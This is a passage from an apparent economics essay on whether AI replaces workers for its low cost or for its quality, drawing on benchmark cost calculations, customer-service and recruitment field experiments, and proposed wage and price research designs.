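*p* > (*a* + *r*) / *h*

Suppose an AI attempt costs $2, reviewing it costs $20, and having a person do the task costs $100. If a person redoes each rejected task, AI saves money at any acceptance rate above 22 percent. At 50 percent, the expected cost is $2 + $20 + $50, or $72. If the reviewers catch every bad output, the final quality is the same as when people did all the work, even though half of the AI's attempts fail.

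In GDPval, a task cost an average of $361 for a person to do and $86 to review, while GPT-5 cost less than a dollar to run. Trying GPT-5 first therefore saves money only if reviewers accept more than about 24 percent of its work. GPT-5 won 39 percent of its comparisons with human work. If reviewers accept that share and a person redoes the rest, the expected cost is about $307 per task. GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper than a professional before review and rework, but only 1.18 times cheaper with them included. The older GPT-4o won 12.5 percent, so trying it first would have cost more than having a person do every task.

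Nearly all the cost of using AI on these tasks is human labor. If GPT-5 had been free, the firm would have saved less than a dollar more per task, while halving the review time would have saved $43. A firm that checks all of the AI's work has little reason to respond to a cut in the model's price, but it should respond to a better model or a faster way of checking.

The cost of running the model matters more on long projects. In mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety capped spending on Fable 5 at $150 per project. The median project in the index cost $200, so a firm that spent the full $150 would need an acceptance rate above 75 percent to save money, even if review were free. On a project at the average price of $633, the firm would need a rate above only 24 percent.

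A firm can also let the AI try again after a failure. If each try has the same chance of success and the firm keeps trying until one succeeds, the expected cost falls to (*a* + *r*)/*p*, or $44 in the example with an acceptance rate of 50 percent. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that repeated tries would make GPT-5 1.63 times cheaper than a professional. They think the estimate could be too low, because people learn to write better instructions and review faster. It could also be too high, because a model that lacks the skill for a task will probably fail at it again.

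### How checking changes the distinction

AI with full review is a third pattern, between AI that matches the worker and AI that is worse but cheap. It counts as capability-driven substitution because review leaves no quality gap in the final output. But it barely passes the equal-cost test, because the final work is no better than before, so the firm would have no reason to prefer AI at equal cost. The saving can also be easy to lose. In the example, the process costs $92 per task at an acceptance rate of 30 percent, and the saving disappears if review costs rise from $20 to $28.

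This pattern also replaces less labor than the acceptance rate suggests. At a 50 percent acceptance rate, the firm still spends $70 on people for every $100 it spent before, with $20 going to review and $50 to redoing failed work. Its spending on labor therefore falls by 30 percent, not 50 percent.

The firm can then decide to stop checking the AI's output. Let *L* be the value it loses when it uses a bad AI output instead of a person's work. Without review, the average cost including this loss is *a* + (1 − *p*)*L*. The average cost is lower with full review only if *L* is greater than *h* + *r*/(1 − *p*).

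| Acceptance rate | Cost per task with review | Tasks people redo | Review pays if a bad output costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | $100 | 78% | $126 |
| 50% | $72 | 50% | $140 |
| 90% | $32 | 10% | $300 |

Suppose the acceptance rate is 50 percent and a bad output costs the firm $80. The firm does best by using everything the AI produces, at $2 per task plus an average loss of $40, so the substitution is cost-driven. If a bad output costs $500, the same firm with the same model should review everything, and the substitution is capability-driven. A researcher therefore can't tell which kind of substitution is happening from a benchmark score alone, and also needs to know how much of the AI's output the firm reviews.

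The last column rises with the acceptance rate because reviewers find fewer errors for the same money. So firms may check less as models improve, and some could stop reviewing everything and accept occasional bad work. The quality gap at those firms would grow even though the AI had improved.

### How these comparisons can mislead

Tests tend to use work that is easy to specify, which favors AI. GDPval's instructions contain everything the model needs, and the tasks leave out conversations with colleagues, proprietary software and knowledge people pick up on the job. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42 percent of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble working out the missing context. In a firm, someone has to supply that context, and if writing it down costs an extra $15 per task, the required acceptance rate in the example rises from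 22 to 37 percent. The Remote Labor Index also leaves out work that involves talking to clients or working in a team. A high score on either test is weaker evidence about a whole job than about a task a firm can hand over in one message.

Missed errors also make AI look better and review look cheaper than it is. Suppose half of the AI's outputs are bad and reviewers catch only 80 percent of them. People then redo 40 percent of tasks instead of 50 percent, so the recorded cost falls from $72 to $62 per task. But one output in ten is now bad and nobody knows it. If each of these costs the firm $300, the hidden loss averages $30 per task and the true cost is $92. The firm's accounts would show the saving at once, but the loss would appear only in later measurements of quality, if at all.

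Using AI as the reviewer can make this worse. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it to match human evaluators' overall acceptance rate for older models. The judge then accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25 percent. Even if it accepted every project that the humans did, about two thirds of the work it passed was below standard. For example, a reviewer could be misled by one project in which GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make a convincing picture of a redesigned bathroom, although the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed. The reviewer would have to open the 3D file to notice.

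AI looks worse when it is compared with better human work than firms were buying. The professionals who set the standard for GDPval had an average of 14 years' experience, but Patwardhan and colleagues calculated the cost of human work from median wages. The AI therefore has to match a senior professional's work, but the estimated saving is based on an ordinary worker's pay. The freelancers in the Remote Labor Index were also experienced, with an average of 89 earlier jobs, and they chose which samples of their work to sell, so many clients probably receive worse work than those samples.

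An output that loses to an expert's can still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked a second group of experts to rate the GPT-5 outputs that had lost. About 29 percent of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in 23 percent the second expert preferred the AI's version. Most of the rest were "acceptable but subpar". If GPT-5 lost about 60 percent of its comparisons, nearly 30 percent of all its outputs were usable but somewhat worse than an expert's. A firm that used these unchanged would accept slightly lower quality to save money, whereas the review formula includes the cost of paying a person to redo them.

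The average gap between AI and human work can hide rare but severe errors. In the same ratings, about 3 percent of GPT-5's losing outputs, or nearly 2 percent of all its outputs, were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. A firm that skipped review would save about $360 per task. Catastrophic errors alone would cancel that saving if they cost an average of $20,000 each, which is plausible in medicine or law but unlikely for most slide decks.

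## Measuring quality after AI takes over the work

Benchmarks measure whether experts approve of a piece of work, but a firm cares more about what happens afterward, such as whether the customer has to call again or the new hire quits. Researchers can measure these outcomes once AI is doing the work. These measurements are usually better evidence about the quality gap than a benchmark score, because they compare AI with the workers the firm would otherwise use and include whatever checking the firm does. But ratings might fall after a firm adopts AI just because the holiday rush has started, so the best studies are field experiments, in which a firm randomly assigns customers or workers to AI.

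### Choosing the measure

| Measure | What it captures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Customer ratings | Whether people liked the service | Most customers leave none, and a friendly wrong answer can score well |
| Repeat contacts | Whether the answer solved the problem | Customers who give up don't come back either |
| Returns and refunds | Bad advice that led to a bad purchase | They take weeks to arrive and depend on the returns policy |
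| Errors found later | Mistakes in work that customers never see | Firms find only the errors they look for |
| Staff retention | Whether recruiters chose suitable people | It also depends on pay, managers and other jobs nearby |

The best measure of quality is usually the one most closely tied to the firm's revenue or costs, because customers can dislike a service and still stay with the firm, as many did with offshore call centers.

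Measured quality can also depend on the time window. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) tested a new AI agent for customer support against the scripted bot already in use. The new agent cut repeat contacts by 15 percent over the two days after a chat, but by only 7 percent over five days. It may have delayed some repeat contacts rather than prevented them.

Researchers also have to decide how much worse AI can be before it fails the test. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) reports an experiment comparing an AI sales agent with 59 human chat associates on 20 shopping and travel sites. The associates are a good baseline because they are the people the AI would replace or support. But the AI counts as "non-inferior" if the researchers can rule out a drop of more than 10 percent in the rate at which visitors become customers, a margin they justify by the AI's lower cost. An AI that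 reliably sold 5 percent less than the staff could pass, even though a site would keep its staff if the costs were equal. Readers should therefore check the margin before taking "non-inferior" to mean that there was no quality gap.

### Alibaba's AI agent

In August 2024 Alibaba tested an AI agent for customer service on Taobao, its online marketplace. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 680,676 chats involving 647 workers. For two weeks, everyone worked without the agent. For the next 17 days, a random group of 302 workers supervised the AI while it answered standardized questions, and handled all other chats themselves. The other 345 continued as before. Only 5.8 percent of chats were suitable for the AI.

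The table gives the estimated effects, with standard errors in parentheses.

| | AI-eligible chats | Other chats | All chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat duration | −16.8% | −1.8% | −3.2% |
| Repeat contact within seven days, in percentage points | +2.3 (1.5) | +0.2 (0.4) | +0.3 (0.4) |
| Customer rating, from 1 to 5 | −0.412 (0.114) | +0.091 (0.033) | +0.055 (0.033) |

On AI-eligible chats, service got faster but ratings fell by nearly a quarter of a standard deviation. Repeat contacts rose, but the increase was statistically significant only when the researchers analyzed the data by hour instead of by day. In the daily analysis, the margin of error runs from a fall of 0.6 points to a rise of 5.2. The AI may therefore have solved somewhat fewer problems than people did.

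The mismatch between ratings and repeat contacts is clearest in the 35 percent of AI-handled chats that the AI finished without human help. These should have been the easiest chats, yet customers rated them 0.86 points lower than similar chats that people handled, even though they were no more likely to make contact again. Wang and colleagues suggest that customers disliked how the AI communicated rather than its solutions.

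Ratings rose slightly on chats that the AI did not handle, apparently because workers with access to the AI switched between customers less often. Since these chats were 94 percent of the total, the small gain outweighed the large loss on chats the AI did handle. Weighting the two effects by their shares gives a net gain of about 0.06 points, close to the estimate for all chats. A firm that tracked only its overall rating would have seen no decline. The gain came from workers using the time the AI saved them to serve other customers better, so it is part of the saving and doesn't show that the AI's replies were as good as a person's.

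### What the rollout reveals about motive

Alibaba gave the agent to all its workers the day after the trial ended. This timing is weak evidence that the company knowingly accepted worse service to save money. Such a quick launch suggests that Alibaba had already decided, or that it relied on figures it watched during the trial, and the overall figures looked fine. It had also launched an AI assistant the day after an earlier trial in which average ratings rose, so the quick launch after this trial's mixed results shows little about how it weighed quality.

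Alibaba paid workers per chat, and it paid them for AI-eligible chats whether or not the AI did the work, so the AI didn't reduce workers' pay per chat during the trial. Managers may have expected to lower these payments later, to need fewer workers, or to improve the AI by using it, but the experiment can't show which of these motives they had.

Whether the substitution was cost-driven depends largely on whether dissatisfied customers later bought less from Alibaba. A useful follow-up would take customers with AI-eligible questions and compare the later purchases of those whose worker had the AI with those whose worker did not.

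### When AI assists the worker instead

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied the earlier trial, which ran for four weeks in January and February 2024 and covered 5,940 Taobao workers with less than a year's experience. About half received an AI assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. They could send, edit or ignore its suggestions, and used them in about a fifth of chats.

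Access to the assistant raised average ratings by 0.04 points and had no clear effect on repeat contacts. Ratings therefore rose slightly when AI helped a person reply but fell when AI replied by itself. The trials covered different workers and questions, so this contrast is only suggestive, but it is consistent with customers disliking talking to an AI even when its answers are adequate.

The average hides large differences between workers. The researchers sorted workers into five groups by their ratings before the trial:

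| Group by earlier rating | Effect of access on ratings |
|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | +0.81 |
| Second fifth | +0.19 |
| Middle fifth | +0.08 |
| Fourth fifth | No clear effect |
| Highest fifth | −0.28 |

Customers of the best workers were also 0.9 percentage points more likely to return with the same problem within three days. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted these workers' routines. The workers spent more time in other chats and replied more slowly when they used it.

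Some of this pattern could be regression to the mean. The lowest group includes workers who had an unlucky month, whose ratings should recover even without AI. Comparing them with workers in the same group who didn't have AI ought to remove this effect. But the estimated gain of 0.81 points is about as large as the full rise in ratings for workers with AI, from 2.18 to 2.98, which would mean that similar workers without AI didn't recover at all. The true gain for weak workers is probably smaller, and the true loss for the best workers may be smaller too.

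If the pattern holds even partly, the same AI could match or beat a firm's weakest workers but be clearly worse than its best ones.

### AI job interviewers in the Philippines

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment in which AI did better than people at job interviews. The experiment took place at PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company that hires customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European firms. PSG received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025 and randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible ones to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The AI followed the same interview guide as the recruiters. Human recruiters then reviewed every interview and test score and decided whom to hire, so the AI took over only the interviewing.

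| Share of applicants who | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Were still employed a month later | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

Offers alone would be a poor measure of quality, because recruiters may have been more lenient after an AI interview. Leniency should lead to more hires who never turn up or soon leave, but that didn't happen. Among people who started the job, about 82 percent in each group were still there a month later. AI interviews therefore produced more workers, and they stayed just as long, which is valuable to a company whose business is filling jobs. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the people hired were no less productive.

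The AI probably did better because it asked more of the questions in the guide. Its median interview covered nine topics, compared with five for human recruiters. The gains came even though 5 percent of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and another 7 percent had technical problems.

Recruiters took longer to decide after AI interviews. Among remote applicants who eventually started work, the median time from interview to decision was 6.7 days with AI and 2.6 days with a human interviewer. The whole hiring process took a median of 22 days with AI and 19 days with a human, though that difference could be due to chance. Recruiters can lose good applicants when they delay, because good applicants often apply to several companies at once, but the figures for job starts already include any such losses.

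### Why low wages strengthen the evidence

Interviewers' wages are low in the Philippines, so replacing them with AI can't save much. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview there costs $2.48. An AI interview costs $1.30, $2.06 or $3.03, depending on the vendor's price, plus $10,000 for setup. Before the setup cost, AI saves at most $1.18 per interview, and at the highest price it costs 55 cents more than a human interviewer. At the middle price, PSG would need 23,810 interviews to recover the setup cost.

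With savings this small, a firm has little reason to accept noticeably worse interviews. The experiment also measured quality directly and found that it stayed the same or improved, so the substitution passes the equal-cost test. If each application leads to one interview, interviewing costs about $54 for each applicant still employed after a month with a human interviewer and $56 with the most expensive AI. Even where AI costs more per interview, its better results almost make up the difference.

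These cost estimates are rough. The researchers deliberately biased them against AI by cutting PSG's own figure for human interviews by a third and raising the vendor's list price. But they did not include the cost of any extra time recruiters may need to review interviews they didn't conduct.

The experiment is strong evidence that this is capability-driven substitution, but weaker evidence about the motives of PSG's managers. PSG began using the AI before these results existed, and 61 percent of the recruiters it surveyed predicted that AI interviews would be lower quality. Managers may also have been thinking of richer countries, where the researchers estimated that a human interview costs $6.37.

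The experiment also covers only one provider, one labor market and one type of job, as *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, points out. Jabarian, who took an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the study, cautions in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* that current voice AI probably suits high-volume, structured roles best.

### Missing ratings and easy cases

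Customers rated only 17 percent of chats in the trial of Alibaba's AI agent. The share was similar with and without AI, so AI probably didn't change who left a rating, but nobody knows what the other customers thought. If they noticed no difference, the average loss on AI-eligible chats was about 0.07 points rather than 0.41. The loss was greater than 0.41 if they were angrier than the customers who left ratings.

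Job applicants also choose whether to complete an AI interview, and only about a quarter of those invited did so in the experiments in *Better Together* (2025). Those who finish a 30-minute interview probably want the job more than those who don't, so a firm that compared them with other applicants would mistake the effect of their motivation for an effect of the AI. Jabarian and Henkel avoided this error by counting everyone PSG assigned to the AI, including people who refused to talk to it.

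AI can also look better than staff because it handles easier cases. Suppose customers rate a firm's staff 4.5 on routine questions and 3.0 on difficult ones. AI then takes over the routine questions and scores 4.2. The firm's ratings are now 4.2 for AI and 3.0 for staff, even though staff scored higher than AI on routine questions.

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares AI and human debt collectors at a Chinese online lender. The lender gives its AI callers nearly all overdue loans with 300 yuan (about $42) or less left to repay, and people eventually take over the larger ones. The researchers compared loans just below and just above this limit, which should otherwise be nearly identical. After a month, AI had collected 9 percentage points less of the overdue amount, and after a year the gap was still 5 points. Once the researchers subtracted callers'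 pay, the gap was no longer statistically significant after about eight months. For these small loans, the lender seems to be using AI for its low cost and roughly breaking even, because savings on wages make up for most of the money AI fails to collect.

At the same lender, improving the AI made the human workers look worse. The improved version collected 3 points more in the first days after a missed payment. The people who took over on day 6 then collected about 2 points less, because the borrowers still in debt were harder to persuade. A firm that measures human performance after adopting AI will therefore tend to underestimate what people could do with the original mix of cases.

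### Losses that appear late

Choi and colleagues also studied larger loans that the lender assigned at random. People called one group of borrowers from the start, while AI called the other group for four days before people took over. When they did, the AI group had repaid 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount. The gap shrank to 0.8 points by day 30 but was still 0.7 points after a year, and borrowers whom the AI had called were 1 to 2 points more likely to miss each of their next 12 monthly payments. A manager who checked only the day-30 gap might have thought the damage was nearly gone.

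Calls from inexperienced staff also collected less at first, but that gap closed within days. The researchers suspect that borrowers feel less obliged to keep a promise made to a machine. A 17-day trial like Alibaba's would miss such a loss, as would any study of only the debt the AI was trying to collect.

### Human rescues and outdated systems

Human supervisors can hide how often AI fails. In Alibaba's trial, people took over 65 percent of the chats the AI started, mostly because the customer's problem was beyond the AI's abilities. After takeovers for that reason, ratings and repeat contacts were about the same as in chats people handled from the start, but the chats took 19 percent longer. The results on AI-eligible chats therefore reflect AI with a person ready to step in. A firm that removed the supervisors to save more money should expect a larger quality gap.

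Handing the chat to a worker helped less once the customer was frustrated. When the monitoring software called in a worker because of frustration, ratings were 0.93 points lower than in comparable human chats and repeat contacts were 6 points higher. These gaps probably overstate the AI's effect, since some of those customers would have been difficult for anyone. But workers also sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions in these chats, so having a worker available does not guarantee that quality fully recovers.

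Field experiments also take so long to publish that the AI they test is often out of date. The latest version of *Generative AI in Action* is from November 2026, but its trial ran in early 2024. The lender's AI callers used scripts and an obviously synthetic voice, and the data on them end in 2023. Newer systems can be much better. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, the new agent raised the share of automated conversations from 63.3 to 80.8 percent while repeat contacts fell. But that test compared two automated systems, so it doesn't measure the gap between AI and people.

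A firm can keep its own estimate current by continuing to send some cases to people at random. The Chinese lender did this with its larger loans. Each month it set aside a random 10 percent of new cases and gave half to AI callers and half to people, so it could measure the gap again each time it upgraded the AI.

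## Using wages, AI prices and new models as tests

Few firms run field experiments on AI, so researchers usually need another way to estimate the quality gap. They can look for an event that changed the cost or quality of AI relative to people, and see which firms switched to AI. A firm switches once the saving exceeds its quality gap, so the saving at that point is an estimate of the gap.

In the earlier example, a person's reply is worth $6 to the firm and an AI reply is worth $5, so the firm uses AI only if an AI reply costs at least $1 less than a person's. If an AI reply costs $1, the firm keeps people at any site where their replies cost less than $2. If an AI reply is worth $6.50 and still costs $1, the firm uses AI wherever a person's reply costs more than 50 cents. At a site where a person's reply costs $1.50, AI is cheaper in both cases, but the firm uses it only if an AI reply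 is worth $6.50, so the firm's choice there shows which case holds.

A researcher needs to know AI's full cost as well as the size of the change, because the same wage rise can cause either cost-driven or capability-driven substitution. Suppose the cost of a person's reply rises from $1.50 to $2.50, and the firm then adopts AI. If AI costs $1, the firm turned down a saving of 50 cents before the rise and accepted one of $1.50 after it. It therefore values the person's higher quality at between those amounts, and the substitution is cost-driven. If AI costs $2.80, the firm adopted it even though it cost 30 cents more than a person, so the substitution is capability-driven.

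### Three designs

| What changes | Firms or tasks to compare | Sign of cost-driven substitution | Sign of capability-driven substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages, with the same AI | Firms on either side of a minimum-wage border, offshore centers whose currencies moved differently, or high-wage and low-wage sites of one firm | Firms keep people where wages are low, although AI would be cheaper | Firms use AI at every site where it costs no more than people |
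| AI's price, with the same model | Users of the model whose price changed, and similar firms that use another model | After a price rise, firms go back to people while AI is still cheaper | Firms keep AI at least until it costs as much as people |
| The model, at the same price | Tasks on which the new model is much better, and tasks on which it is about the same | Firms adopt a model that still does worse than people | Firms wait for a model that does at least as well as people |

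Exchange rates may provide the clearest wage test. When the Philippine peso falls against the dollar, an American firm pays less for the same human agents, while its customers and the dollar price of its AI stay the same. A minimum-wage rise is harder to interpret because it can also raise the pay of people who check the AI's work. If checking a reply takes a fifth as long as writing one, a wage rise that adds 50 cents to the cost of a person's reply also adds 10 cents to the cost of an AI reply, so the saving from using AI grows by only 40 cents. Another test compares sites of one firm that pay different wages. These sites share managers and software, but they may serve different customers or work in languages that AI handles less well.

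The release of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, works like a price cut if the model matches a paid one that firms already use. Usage limits could also serve as a test. A firm that reaches the limit on its AI subscription can pay for more, use a worse model or give the remaining work to people. A researcher could compare firms that reach the limit with firms just below it.

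Setup costs and habit complicate all three designs. Suppose the firm with the $1 gap switches in either direction only if it gains at least 50 cents per reply. It adopts AI when the saving reaches $1.50 and goes back to people only when the saving falls to 50 cents. A study of adoption alone would overestimate the gap, and a study of reversals alone would underestimate it.

### Why many firms do not respond

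A firm responds to a change only if the change pushes it past its threshold. If an AI reply is worth $5, the firm in the example gives up $1 in value to save $3, which leaves it $2 ahead. It would still use AI if wages fell by a fifth or AI's full cost doubled. If the reply were worth $6.50, the firm would be $3.50 ahead and would also keep using AI after either change. If the reply were worth only $1.50, the firm would keep its staff even if AI were free.

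A study of three such firms would find no response to changes in wages or AI prices, even though one uses AI because it is cheap, one would use it even at equal cost, and one does not use it at all. The study could distinguish the two that use AI only if the full cost of AI rose to between $3 and $4.50, where only the firm with the $6.50 reply would keep using it. A null result is therefore informative only if the change in wages or prices was large compared with the firms' distance from the threshold.

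Changes in model prices are often too small to test whether AI replaces workers for its quality or for its low cost. When people review all of the AI's work, as in the GDPval calculation, even tripling the model's price would barely change the full cost of using AI.

### A regression for adoption

With enough firms and enough variation, a researcher could estimate

*A* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*R* + *b*₂*Q* + *b*₃(*R* × *Q*) + *e*

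*A* is the percentage of a task that a firm gives to AI. *R*, the relative cost, is the full cost of a person's work minus the full cost of AI's, in dollars per task. *Q* is AI's quality score minus the person's score on the same task, and *e* covers everything else. With repeated observations, the researcher would also give each firm and each month its own constant.

- *b*₀ is AI's share when it costs the same and scores the same as people. A low value suggests that habit, setup costs or distrust holds firms back.
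- *b*₁ is the effect of one more dollar of saving when AI and people score the same.
- *b*₂ is the effect of one more point of quality when AI and people cost the same.
- *b*₃ is how much the effect of a dollar changes with each extra point of quality.

The ratio of *b*₂ to *b*₁ is the most useful result because it estimates the dollar value firms place on a point of quality. Suppose a dollar of saving per task raises AI's share by 4 percentage points, a point of quality raises it by 1, and *b*₃ is near zero. A point of quality is then worth 25 cents per task. If AI scores 8 points below people, firms value the lost quality at $2 per task, so those that adopt AI to save $3 per task are choosing it for its low cost.

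Firms care about savings even when AI is as good as people, so a large *b*₁ does not prove that substitution is cost-driven. A negative *b*₃ is more suggestive, because it means that savings matter most where AI does worse, as they would if firms were accepting poor work because it is cheap. But *b*₃ could also be negative because firms with good AI have already given it nearly all of the task, so a further saving can't raise its share much. A positive *b*₃ would fit firms that set a minimum standard of quality and ignore the price of anything below it.

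When *R* is set to zero, the equation predicts how much firms would use AI if it cost the same as people, which is a statistical version of the equal-cost test. The prediction is reliable only if the sample includes enough firms where the two costs are close. If AI costs a tenth as much as people at every firm, the prediction is mostly a guess. Errors in the quality scores also tend to shrink *b*₂, which makes quality look less valuable to firms than it is.

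### Evidence from wages

Researchers have barely used these designs to study why current AI replaces workers. Spending records from the payments company Ramp can show firms paying AI vendors instead of freelancers, and *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) uses a simulation to vary AI's cost from 70 to 100 percent of the wage. But there seems to be almost no research on how real firms' use of AI changes after a rise in the minimum wage or a change in exchange rates. The closest evidence comes from comparing jobs that pay different amounts.

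In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) study jobs that pay workers more than they could earn elsewhere, for example because of a union contract or a licensing rule. In their model, a firm automates a task if the machine's cost per unit of output is no higher than the worker's. The extra pay raises the worker's cost, so among tasks that are equally easy to automate, the firm tends to start with those where workers receive extra pay.

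Their American data from 1980 to 2016 fit this prediction. On average, automation displaced workers from jobs that paid about 35 percent more than the workers' alternatives. Within groups of similar workers exposed to automation, wages fell most between the 70th and 95th percentiles, where many of these well-paid jobs were.

This is good evidence that wages influence what firms automate, but it doesn't show that firms accepted worse work. Suppose a worker does a task for $27 and could earn $20 elsewhere, while a machine does it equally well for $24. The high wage triggers automation, but the machine's work is no worse, so the substitution counts as capability-driven. It is also wasteful, because the firm saves $3 by spending $24 to free labor worth $20. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that such losses canceled 60 to 90 percent of the productivity gains from automation over the period. Their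 data end before generative AI.

A more recent comparison, *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026), found a weaker role for wages. It uses AI agent configurations from the code-sharing site GitHub to score how much each occupation has adopted agents. Adoption was higher in better-paid occupations, but the estimated effect of wages fell by about 40 percent once the researchers accounted for whether current tools could do the occupation's tasks. So part of the apparent response to high wages is a response to what AI can do. Among occupations that require a master's degree or more, adoption fell as wages rose. People who share agent configurations are probably not typical employers.

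Low wages should instead delay automation. Latif's *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work* (2026) studies online freelancers in Kenya. Freelancers in developing regions have won offshored jobs by charging less, and he warns that AI could erode this advantage. He scored the tasks in writing, virtual assistance, transcription and software development, and found high potential for disruption in all four. He then surveyed 52 freelancers in Nairobi and interviewed 20 of them. They reported more competition and changes in how they worked, but how much they feared losing work depended partly on whether they adapted their skills and used AI themselves.

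The study does not compare clients who pay different wages for similar work, so it does not test whether low rates delay automation. Even if low-paid freelancers kept more of their work, the reason could be either cost or quality. Clients who keep a freelancer who costs less than AI may be choosing the cheaper option, while those who keep one who costs more probably think the freelancer's work is better. Determining which reason applies would require knowing the freelancers' rates and the full cost of using AI for the same jobs.

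### Evidence from AI prices

Companies that host the same open-weight model often charge different prices for nearly the same quality. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) used daily changes in these prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, to measure how price affects usage. A host that cut its price by 10 percent gained slightly more than 10 percent in usage. Some of that gain must come from other hosts' customers, so the effect on total AI use is probably smaller.

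Usage appears much less sensitive to price in comparisons between different models or tasks. *State of AI* (2026), also based on OpenRouter data, reports that models priced 10 percent lower have only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more usage. Anthropic examined a million business requests to Claude from August 2025 and found that tasks costing 10 percent more had about 3 percent less usage, after adjusting for the type of task. Without that adjustment, costlier tasks had more usage. Expensive models tend to be better and expensive tasks tend to be more valuable, so these comparisons understate the effect of price.

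Buyers seem willing to pay for quality. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90 percent less than closed ones with the same benchmark scores, yet handled less than 30 percent of usage. Either buyers value something that benchmarks don't measure, or the price difference is too small to matter to them. Neither explanation implies that buyers think AI is better than people, since a firm can buy the best available model and still get worse work than its former staff produced.

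None of this research measures whether firms replaced or rehired workers, and there seem to be no studies of how hiring responded to the AI price rises and usage limits of 2026. HR Brew's *Will employing AI instead of humans really help companies’ bottom lines?* reported early that year that OpenAI's chief executive was considering charging by usage, like a utility. A move from flat subscriptions to metered prices would be a useful test, because costs would rise much more for heavy users than for light users of the same model.

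Ravindran and colleagues cite a forecast that AI will come to cost more per solved problem than many offshore call center agents do. If that happens, call centers may offer a larger test. A center that kept AI at that price might value its quality, but it might also find it hard to return to human agents. Jason Schloetzer, a business professor at Georgetown, told HR Brew that firms can't easily rehire whole teams once they have redesigned their work around AI.

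### The cost of accuracy

Firms may also leave tasks to people because a sufficiently accurate system costs too much to build. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* summarizes research on this by a group that includes Neil Thompson of MIT. The group identified 414 tasks that computer vision could perform, asked people who do them how accurate a system must be, and estimated the cost of reaching that accuracy.

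One example is a bakery with five bakers who earn $48,000 each and spend 6 percent of their time checking ingredients. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year, far less than a suitable system would cost. In the American economy outside farming, 36 percent of jobs had at least one task that computer vision could do, but only 8 percent had one that was worth automating.

The researchers found that the share of work worth automating grows steadily only if costs fall exponentially. This suggests that few tasks are near the threshold at any time, so an ordinary price cut should move few of them across it. Sharing systems between firms has a larger effect. If vendors sold systems to whole industries at competitive prices, the tasks worth automating would account for up to 88 percent of the pay for vision tasks, compared with 23 percent when each firm builds its own. The launch of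 such a service could therefore act as a large price cut with accuracy unchanged.

These estimates can't distinguish the two motives, because they assume that the AI is as accurate as the workers. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, let the firm choose its level of accuracy instead. AI improves predictably with more data and computing power, but each further improvement costs more. Suppose a firm spends $200,000 on inspection, and halving the AI's error rate quadruples the system's cost:

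| AI error rate | Cost of the system | Remaining human work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| 10% | $5,000 | $80,000 | $85,000 |
| 5% | $20,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| 2.5% | $80,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 |

The firm does best with a 5 percent error rate and people doing the rest of the work, even though it could buy a better system. Li and colleagues found that this kind of partial automation is often the cheapest choice. They estimate that firms acting alone would find it worthwhile to automate work that accounts for about 11 percent of the pay for vision tasks, mostly through partial automation.

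If people bring the final output up to the old standard, the substitution is capability-driven, even though the AI alone makes more errors than they do. The quality measure in the regression should therefore be based on the finished work, not the model's first attempt.

### When price and quality change together

New models often change price and quality at once, so it is hard to tell which one firms respond to. In *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026) tried to separate the two using OpenAI's price cuts and model releases in 2023 and 2024. To look for suspected AI-written reviews on Trustpilot, they compared unverified reviews with verified ones in the week before and the week after each event. The share of one-star ratings among unverified reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points relative to verified reviews, and this increase was driven by new models rather than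 price cuts.

That seems to show quality had been holding the reviewers back. But at OpenAI's early 2023 price, generating a typical 33-word review cost about a hundredth of a cent, so a price cut saved almost nothing. The new models also arrived alongside price changes. GPT-4o launched at half the price of GPT-4 Turbo, and GPT-4 Turbo launched on the same day as a price cut for an older model.

Benchmarks that record both cost and performance can help researchers find cleaner comparisons. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) tested 24 models on 690 simulated office tasks, such as scheduling meetings and updating customer records. It also counted harmful side effects, such as emails sent to the wrong person.

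| Comparison | Model | Cost per task, in cents | Tasks completed | Harmful side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar quality, lower price | GPT-5 | 5.0 | 84% | 13% |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.7 | 84% | 13% |
| Similar price, better quality | GPT-4o | 6.8 | 69% | 15% |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.7 | 92% | 3% |
| Lower price and better quality | GPT-4 Turbo | 30.7 | 61% | 22% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.6 | 96% | 3% |

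Firms are probably responding to price if they hand over more work to AI when DeepSeek-V4-Pro becomes available, and to quality if they do so when Gemini 3.5 Flash replaces GPT-4o. These matches are approximate because the tasks have been public since 2024, and newer models may have been trained on the answers.

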